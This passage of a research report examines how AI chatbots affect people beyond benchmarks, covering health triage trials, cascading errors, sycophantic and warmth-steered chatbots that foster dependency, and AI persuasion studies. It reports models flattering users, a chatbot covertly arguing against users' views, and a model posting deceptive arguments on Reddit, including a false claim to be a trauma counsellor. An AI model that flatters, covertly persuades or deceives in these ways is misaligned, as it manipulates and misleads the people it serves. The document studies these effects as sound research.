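OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. According to The Star, the company told the New York Times that its current models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could help in cases like the headache, where a participant left out the crucial detail, but they would help less when people hear the right answer and don't use it.

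Recent tests of newer systems have mostly used written cases. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases in 16 versions each. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports results from six models on the same 60 cases. When the cases were in everyday language, accuracy was 78.7% when the models answered freely and 84.4% when they had to reply with one letter, although the models and illnesses were the same. Neither test involved patients, who might forget to mention something.

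Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the trial best placed to show whether the gap persists. It enrolled 6,360 people, who made a first guess about a case and then revised it with either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, so it can show whether each person improved. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

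The gap also depends on who is using the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students can recognise which details matter and judge a list of possible diagnoses, the steps at which the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy. But medical training doesn't remove the risk of accepting a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors, who did not know that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the model helped them overall but also misled them. A company that ran its trial on doctors would learn little about how well the public would use the model.

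### What ImpactBench measures

Medicine is not the only field in which good scores have failed to turn into good results. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law. One is a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67% of cases despite strong results in internal validation. They identify three recurring problems: a convenient measure replaces the one that matters, a short test hides what happens later, and an average hides harm to particular groups. A collection of failures can't show how often benchmarks mislead, but it does show that the problem is not confined to chatbots. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility instead, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

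$$\text{utility} = \text{capability after using the system} - \text{capability before}$$

The baseline can also be what the person could do unaided at the same time. The Oxford trial made a similar comparison, between people using a chatbot and people using their usual sources, and the chatbot group did worse at naming a condition.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions, aims to make effects on people part of routine testing. The researchers scored ten models on 809 metrics covering psychological, physical and social life. Each metric describes a behaviour, such as guiding a student towards a solution, that is considered good or bad for people on the basis of published research or expert opinion. They simulated 48,540 conversations, six per metric for each model, and used another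 language model to judge whether the behaviour occurred.

The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviours 16.3% of the time. The gap between the best and worst model was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. The rankings changed with the user's age and with the weight given to each metric, so an overall ranking depends partly on what its makers consider important.

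In the cases that experts reviewed, their majority verdict agreed with the automated judge 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.667. Together these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in half of the cases:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.667$$

This is good evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviours in a transcript, but it doesn't show that real users would have said what the simulated ones did, or that anyone would have been better or worse off afterwards. In the Oxford trial, a perfect judge would have reported that the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, but the people in those conversations named one only half as often.

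Validating ImpactBench as a predictor would require a trial in which people used the ten models and researchers measured an outcome, such as how much those people learned. If people learned more from the models that scored better on learning, the scores would have some predictive validity. Until then, ImpactBench measures how often models show a wide range of behaviours that people have reason to think matter.

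### From one component to the next

Errors can spread beyond the person who first receives them. Patients repeat a chatbot's opinion to their doctor or family, and authors copy fabricated references from one another. An error can also grow inside a product before anybody sees it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" to describe how the parts of an AI system act on one another's outputs and produce a combined effect.

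Their example is a mental health chatbot at work. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A service from another company classifies these messages as a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. A language model then writes a reply that follows the plan, and the employer receives a formal report about what may have been one stressful afternoon. The language model did what the plan required, so a test of that model alone would have found nothing wrong.

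Neumann and Singh also describe a cascade of organisations, in which one company makes the language model, another runs the classifier and the employer sets the rules. Each usually sees only its own part, so when something goes wrong, it may be unclear who caused it or who should fix it. The model's maker has a further problem before release, because many of the products that will use the model don't exist yet. The example is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh don't estimate how often cascades cause harm. They want audits of whole systems as well as tests of models, because a system's parts can cancel out one another's faults or amplify them.

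### One error repeated 1,000 times

Many products and people rely on the same few models, so their errors are likely to be correlated: if one user gets a wrong answer, others who ask the same thing probably will too. This makes errors harder to catch. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot a health question, and 1,000 get a wrong answer. Each of the 1,000 then asks a friend to check by putting the same question to the same chatbot. The number of errors that survive the check is

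$$1{,}000 \times P(\text{check is wrong} \mid \text{answer is wrong})$$

If the errors are independent and every answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, about ten of the 1,000 friends will also get a wrong answer, and the other 990 will get one that conflicts with the original. If all 1,000 errors instead come from one question about mixing two medicines, which the model always gets wrong, every friend will get the same wrong answer and the check will make everyone more confident in it. Switching to another company's app won't help if it runs on the same model. If it runs on a different model that shares half of the first one's mistakes, the check will miss 500 errors.

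The error rate is 1% in both cases, so a benchmark that reports only an average can't distinguish them. A tester would have to ask each question many times and see whether the errors cluster. The advantage of repeated errors is that a company can remove all 1,000 with a single correction once somebody finds the cause.

Real errors fall somewhere in between. GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people who described the same headache differently, so using one model doesn't guarantee the same mistake. But others who left out the word "suddenly", as the first person did, may well have received the same bad advice. In that case, the error would be concentrated among people who don't know which symptoms matter.

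An update that seems to affect only a model's tone can introduce correlated errors for every user at once, as with the warmth-tuned models that Bengio and colleagues describe. If such a model had been wrong 10% of the time before tuning, an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points would mean two to four times as many errors. A company looking at its benchmark scores, which barely changed, would have seen little reason to delay the release.

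## Shifts in reliance: month-long trials of companionable and sycophantic chatbots

Making a chatbot warmer can also change how much people want to talk to it and come to depend on it. These changes can take weeks to develop, so researchers have to repeatedly give people the same model and question them about it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,534 adults in Britain in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, also varied the model's warmth by degrees to measure the effect of each level.

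### Warmth as an adjustable dose

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the next layer works from those. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer shifts what the model writes in a particular direction:

$$\text{steered activations} = \text{original activations} + \lambda v$$

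Here *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, +1 adds the vector, and −1 subtracts it.

Kirk and colleagues wanted a vector for what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had human experiences and showing interest in getting closer to the user. They used language models to write about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They then trained *v* so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, because steering requires access to a model's activations.

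Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but participants could have talked the model out of them and so changed the level of warmth they received. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, warmth moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale in models that had only written instructions, and by less than 0.25 points in the steered model.

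In a preliminary test with 297 people, perceived warmth rose steadily with *λ* and the replies stayed coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at *λ* = −1.5 to 88.6% at *λ* = +1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trials. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

### Four weeks of conversation

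The main trial enrolled 2,028 people and randomly assigned each to one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

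The main analysis pools the two positive doses and compares them with the two negative ones. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more so. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

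Attachment did not fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues use to measure separation distress. Relationship-seeking models raised this distress by an average of 6 points. It also rose during the month at every dose, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

Addiction research distinguishes "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A smoker can crave cigarettes that have stopped being enjoyable. In the trial, people who used the relationship-seeking models liked them less as the weeks passed but wanted them more.

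This matters for the A/B tests and preference ratings that companies use, because they mostly capture early liking. The table compares an early reading with the result after four weeks. For engagement, the early reading comes from the first session of the main trial. For the other two outcomes, it comes from people who had only one session.

| Effect of relationship-seeking models, in points out of 100 | Early reading | After four weeks |
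|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model is | 11 | 4 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 1.3 (could be chance) | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 0.9 (could be chance) | 4.9 |

First-session ratings correctly showed that people found the warmer models more engaging, but they overstated the lasting advantage almost threefold. A one-session trial would also have missed the growing demand for AI companionship.

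Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting of 0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the discomfort people feel around robots that look almost human.

Four weeks with a warm, relationship-seeking model brought no measurable benefit to psychosocial health. On a score for emotional health that combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing, warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 standard deviations and could be due to chance. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but that benefit shrank over the month.

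The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. Participants rated how much they wanted to bring problems to the chatbot between sessions and whether they had acted on what it told them. Personal conversations raised their reliance score by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while relationship-seeking by the model raised it by 2.7. So the same update could have quite different effects in a product people use for policy research and one they use for comfort.

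### Is it dependency?

Kirk and colleagues fitted a trend line to each person's ratings to see whether liking and wanting diverged in individuals. They found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they called a signal of dependency. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared personal conversations with a warm model to political conversations with a cold one, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

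The word "dependency" is too strong for this classification, which uses only the direction of each trend, so even a slight drift counts. Wanting also rose on average in every group as the trial ended. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes the patterns as addiction-like. Kirk and colleagues are more careful. They point out that larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, while their largest dose weakened attachment. Severe addiction also continues despite harm, and they found no average harm from warmth. They think a habit that crowds out healthier activities may be a better comparison.

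Besides using questionnaires, they let participants choose at the end whether to leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The reported odds ratio implies that about 28% did so after a single session. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate dose but also fairly common at the coldest one, so warm models did not produce significantly more of them overall. People may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, so the choice is a rough measure of attachment.

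### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

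The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (use that seems compulsive or unhealthy). They found no significant effect of version or type of conversation on any of the four. The conversations did differ. For example, the engaging voice showed more signs of affection and support than the neutral one, but its users did not show more in return. Testing the model alone would have detected a change in behaviour that had no detectable effect on people.

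That result comes from a revised version of the paper. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the original findings, in which voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjustment for time spent. That kind of adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the engaging voice keeps people who are having a bad month talking for an hour, and text does not. Among people who talked for an hour, the voice group would then include more unhappy people than the text group, even though random assignment had made the full groups alike.

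The null result also doesn't rule out small effects. With about 327 people per version, a simple comparison would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but the steering trial could still detect much smaller differences than this trial could.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes whichever version they had. The heaviest tenth of users saw less of other people and became more dependent on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so the trial cannot show that the extra use caused harm. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot for company, or long hours with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. The heaviest users were most often in the condition with the engaging voice and no set topic, so perhaps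 the version affects how long people talk, but this group had fewer than 100 people.

### Who uses ChatGPT this way

Phang and colleagues also analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They used 25 automated classifiers, similar to the graders in deployment simulation, to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on heavy users of the voice mode, meaning anyone who on at least one day ranked among the top 1,000 users by messages sent.

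Even among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. The share of conversations containing a given sign rose steeply within the top tenth of users for that sign, and it exceeded half for a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, warns that platform-wide averages may hide effects on such a small group.

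The classifiers seem to detect something real, because among the about 400 people for whom the researchers had both conversations and survey answers, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered them more often. Over three months, emotional involvement mostly stayed flat or declined, but it increased for a minority. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives caused those increases.

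### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy more directly, in five studies completed in spring 2026 with a total of 3,075 people in the United States. Each study used the same version of GPT-4o, instructed either to affirm the user's views (the sycophantic model) or to offer several perspectives without taking sides (the neutral model).

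In the longest study, researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there. The difference would probably be smaller in everyday conversations.

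People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The sycophantic model reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral model. The shift appeared early and lasted for the full three weeks, so a shorter trial might have detected it. People who used the sycophantic model were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others.

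Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The preference for advice was one of four main outcomes, and the other three (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and inflated self-regard) showed no significant change. Satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure, so that result deserves less weight until another trial replicates it.

One of the shorter studies may explain the effect. After a single conversation with the sycophantic model, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. In another of these studies, 500 people briefly tried all three models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to protect them from sycophancy.

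The two long trials found opposite trends in how well people felt the chatbot understood them. In the steering trial, people felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the decline was faster with warmer models. Ibrahim and colleagues found a gradual increase, which was steeper with the sycophantic model. The trials used different models and questions, and half the people in the steering trial were arguing about policy. Any of these could explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a company can't assume that a trend measured with one chatbot will hold for another.

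### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users, and again about a year later, when 439 (37%) responded. People who used it intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship later. Users with higher engagement in the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing.

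The survey covers a far longer period than the trials, but it has no randomly assigned comparison group. Zhang and colleagues accounted for people's wellbeing at the start, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so they can't establish which changed first. Someone who lost touch with friends after moving house might become unhappy and turn to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same correlation. The estimated link through in-person contact is also very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of chatbot engagement.

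Most of those missing from the second survey had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. However, heavier users and happier people were also less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't account for differences they did not measure.

### Using the curve before a release

The steering trial suggests a way for a company to forecast the effect of a warmer model without waiting for its own month-long trial. The company would place the old and candidate models on the dose scale, read the expected outcome for each from a curve, and multiply the difference by the number of people exposed:

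$$\text{extra cases} = N \times [f(\lambda_{\text{new}}) - f(\lambda_{\text{old}})]$$

Here *f*(*λ*) is the share of people expected to show the outcome at dose *λ*, and *N* is the number of people who use the chatbot about as much as the trial's participants did. Suppose 10 million people have a short personal conversation with it every weekday. The old model is at 0.28 and the candidate at 0.45. If the curve gave a 23% chance of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less at the old dose, and 24% at the new one, the forecast would be 100,000 more people with that pattern. (The two models and their percentages are invented.)

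To place models on the scale, Kirk and colleagues collected one reply to each of 100 prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.39. This test is quick enough to run before every release, but single replies can miss warmth that builds up during a conversation. People may also respond differently to two models with the same score, since one might joke a lot while the other claims to have feelings.

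Reading an effect from the curve is harder. The nearest doses people tried were 0 and 0.5, so the value at 0.28 depends on the shape of the line drawn between them. The dose of 0 is also the least reliable, since users could more easily change the style of the unsteered model. The effects peak somewhere near 0.5, so a company that assumed a straight line could get the direction wrong. For example, a candidate at 0.9 would be warmer than a model at 0.5 but probably less habit-forming.

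The published effects also compare warm models with cold ones, a much bigger change than a normal update. The average doses in the two groups were 0.75 and −0.75, a difference of 1.5, and moving from 0.28 to 0.45 is about a ninth of that. If the effect were linear, the 6-point rise in separation distress would shrink to about 0.7 points. The true figure could be higher, because the curve is probably steeper below the peak, but detecting it would still take a large trial.

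### Exposure and who takes part

The forecast assumes a fixed amount of use, although people may use a warmer model more. The steering trial had fixed daily sessions, so every group had about the same amount of conversation. This made it a clean test, but it could not measure any effect of extra use. The MIT and OpenAI trial allowed extra use but could not show what it caused. A company could find out by randomly giving some volunteers a daily time limit and comparing their outcomes with those of volunteers who had none.

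The people who complete a study may also differ from those who will use the product.

| Study | Length | People | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 91% of those who began the conversations |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,539 recruited | 39% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, longest study | 3 weeks | 1,364 | 84% of those with a chatbot |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | 1,182 | 37% |

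The steering trial did well on this measure, and its dropout rate did not vary with dose. But its participants were paid adults who knew the conversations would end after a month. They also had a button for reporting harm and received weekly advice, both of which could have made the chatbot less risky for them than for someone alone at night. The MIT and OpenAI trial lost most of the people it recruited, including anyone who tired of the chatbot or of the questionnaires.

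The trials' averages could also conceal rare harms, as in an A/B test. If warm models lowered emotional health by a full standard deviation in one person in 20 and affected no one else, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. The steering trial's confidence interval only just excludes a larger fall. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find stronger effects in people with weaker social ties, which is mildly reassuring. But they sampled the general public, and Phang and colleagues found heavy emotional use concentrated in a group that such a sample would barely include. A company concerned about those users would have to recruit them deliberately, with clinical support, and estimate a separate curve for them.

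A month's results also can't simply be extended to a year. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week in the steering trial, which over a year would be about 100 points, the full length of the scale. Much of the increase came from the approaching end of the trial, so distress might level off or fall if people kept their access. Effects on friendships, by contrast, could take many months to become visible.

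Kirk and colleagues did not use their curve to forecast the effects of a particular release, so its accuracy for that purpose is unknown. A company could test it by recording a forecast before launch, randomly keeping some consenting users on the old model for several months while the rest get the new one, and then asking both groups the questions from the trial.

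## Persuasion: one conversation compared with eight weeks of exposure

Political persuasion is one of the few effects that researchers have measured both in a short, arranged conversation and over weeks of more ordinary use. The short conversation moved opinion about twenty times as far as the weeks of use did. A company that ran only the short test before a release would need to know why the results differ so much.

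### A short test against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of test that a company could complete before a release. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on political views, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

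AI moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did, and it beat every group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
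| Debaters who came back after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models were only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

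In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations.

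A company could use the same design to compare a candidate model with the one it replaces. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models this way with 19,145 people, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. This design provides a better proxy than asking people how persuasive a text seems, which was the main basis of OpenAI's political persuasion rating for its o1 model. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that such impressions rarely match a message's actual effect.

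A measured change in attitude may predict behaviour poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. The version of a model that changes attitudes most may therefore not be the one that increases petition signing most.

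### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally;
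- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The gap is about elevenfold in standard deviations and twentyfold in points, partly because the smaller figure is rounded to a whole point. (The 21 points are also not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 13, which are points on a scale of agreement and not a share of people.)

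The true covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow that, perhaps by a lot. Either way, the experiment rules out a covert effect anywhere near as large as the open one.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That argument is about how many people have such conversations, so it doesn't imply that a short test exaggerates the effect on people who have them.

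### Why the effects differ

The two conditions differed in much more than length, including in how many people encountered the argument. Everyone in the open group was meant to have a conversation about the policy. In the covert group, the chatbot waited for people to raise the topic, and some may never have done so, though they still count towards the average.

This matters a great deal for interpreting the result. Suppose the covert argument worked exactly as well as the open one on anybody who encountered it. The average would still be only 0.034 if about 9% of the group did so, since

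$$\frac{0.034}{0.36} \approx 0.09$$

If few people encountered the covert argument, its effect could grow several times over during an election campaign, when more people ask about the policy. If everyone encountered it many times, covert argument hardly works, and the effect would stay small.

Attention also differed, because someone who has agreed to discuss a policy for fifteen minutes reads a long series of claims about it, while someone who wants help with a household budget may skim past a stray remark about taxes. Adding thirty more such remarks would reveal a chatbot's hidden purpose. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limiting the models to human length and speed cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Conversation itself also matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025)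 found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a single message from it.

Openness is a less likely explanation, because knowing an argument's purpose seems to make little difference. If it made people resist, the open conversation would have been weaker than the covert one, but it was stronger. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, while removing the AI's facts and counterarguments did. Secrecy therefore probably matters mainly because it limits how much a chatbot can argue.

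Over eight weeks, participants also talk to other people, such as a colleague who might dispute the chatbot's argument. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory but that a later correction reversed the increase. Their corrections addressed the false claims directly, which ordinary news may not do.

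Finally, the effect of a conversation fades. If the researchers asked about the policy soon after the open conversation, they measured its effect near its peak, while some of the covert arguments were already weeks old. Three studies show how much of the effect can disappear.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | 36–42% |
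| Chen, Kalla and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the last of these, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the conversation. The effect on opinions does not seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40% of it survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. Instead, 14% remained, which suggests that most of the change disappears early and a small part lasts, although the studies used different models and issues.

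### From one conversation to an electorate

To turn an effect per conversation into an effect on public opinion, one needs at least two more factors, much as the basic harm product needs a behaviour rate and a number of users:

$$\text{population shift} = q \times e \times r$$

Here *q* is the share of people who ever have such a conversation, *e* is the immediate shift it produces, and *r* is the share of that shift that lasts until the date that matters, such as an election. Chen, Kalla and colleagues similarly separate receiving a message from accepting it, and note that most studies of AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

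Take an electorate of 100 million and the 21-point effect of one open conversation, with *r* set to 1 for the moment.

| Share who have the conversation | Shift across the electorate | People whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 points | 21 million |
| 4.8% | 1 point | 1 million |
| 1.7% | 0.36 points | 357,000 |
| 0.9% | 0.19 points | 192,000 |

The two lowest shares come from real attempts to start such conversations. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that 1.7% of the voters targeted by one American campaign replied to its chatbot's text messages. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that 73 of 8,000 people, or 0.9%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Both shares probably overestimate *q*, because replying to a text message takes much less commitment than arguing for 14 minutes. If the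 election is ten months away and *r* is 0.14, the figure of 357,000 people falls to about 50,000.

In the 4.8% row, open persuasion has the same total effect as the covert chatbot, if everyone uses that chatbot. At lower shares, the covert chatbot has the larger effect. Its 1-point effect is already an average over everybody who used it, whereas the 21-point effect of open persuasion still has to be multiplied by the share of people who would have the conversation. With a realistic share, the covert chatbot could therefore change more opinions in total, even though its average effect per user is about twenty times smaller. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used a chatbot. At that rate, the covert effect would be about half a point across all adults, assuming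 all the users had the same company's product and it behaved the same way.

The calculation also assumes that people who would choose such a conversation respond like paid volunteers. People who choose one might be easier to persuade because they are curious, or harder because they enjoy arguing. Tadepalli suspects that people who sign up for these experiments hold their views less firmly than most, which would make *e* too high for everyone else.

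An AI company is better placed than a campaign to estimate *q*. Before a release, it can use an automated grader, like the kind OpenAI uses in deployment simulation, to count how often a subject comes up in its production traffic. It could then combine that share with the result of a short test to make a forecast, but nobody has yet checked such a forecast against an outcome like the one Velez and colleagues measured. Nor has anyone shown that a model that moves opinion further in a 14-minute test also does so over eight weeks of ordinary use, which is the comparison a company choosing between two versions would care about.

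### How much a one-point shift matters

One point is a meaningful effect in politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two earlier persuasion experiments, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point and notes that this can matter a great deal in a close race. But many people who change their minds about one economic policy will still vote for the same party.

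A model's effect on total support depends on which side it argues for as well as how persuasive it is. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever view each person held. If opinion had been evenly divided, supporters and opponents would have moved towards each other, and the total on each side might have stayed the same. A model that argued for the same side with everyone would shift the total, but it could win over only the people who disagreed with that side. If they were half the electorate and each had a 1% chance of switching, support would rise by half a percentage point.

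Evidence from real elections can't settle whether effects of this size exist. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion was missing from the 2026 American midterms, because Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is a reasonable argument against a huge effect, but the evidence mostly concerns advertisements, not conversations, and polls that can be wrong by four points could easily miss a shift of one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes a stronger case for doubting a large effect. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention, which is difficult, and then change a view the person already holds, which Simon considers harder still.

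Where people offer their attention freely, a test before release can even underestimate how persuasive a model will be. Linch describes an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Contractors working for OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's forum-style arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich covertly used the same model to post on the forum, it changed minds at about the 98th percentile of real users. The two figures measure different things, and the live posts also contained lies, including one account's claim to be a trauma counsellor. The experiment was widely criticised as unethical, but a company trying to forecast misuse would have to allow for people who use models to deceive in the same way.

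An eight-week study of one policy may also be too short and too narrow to show what a popular chatbot could do. Its makers could instruct it to raise a subject without waiting for the user to do so, and a slight bias on dozens of subjects might add up to a change in how people vote. Velez and colleagues' result makes a rapid shift on a single issue look unlikely. To find out which feature of the covert condition kept the effect small, researchers would have to vary the features separately. They would need to test open and covert arguments, each delivered either once or over eight weeks, count how often each person encountered the argument, and keep the delay before the final questions the same.

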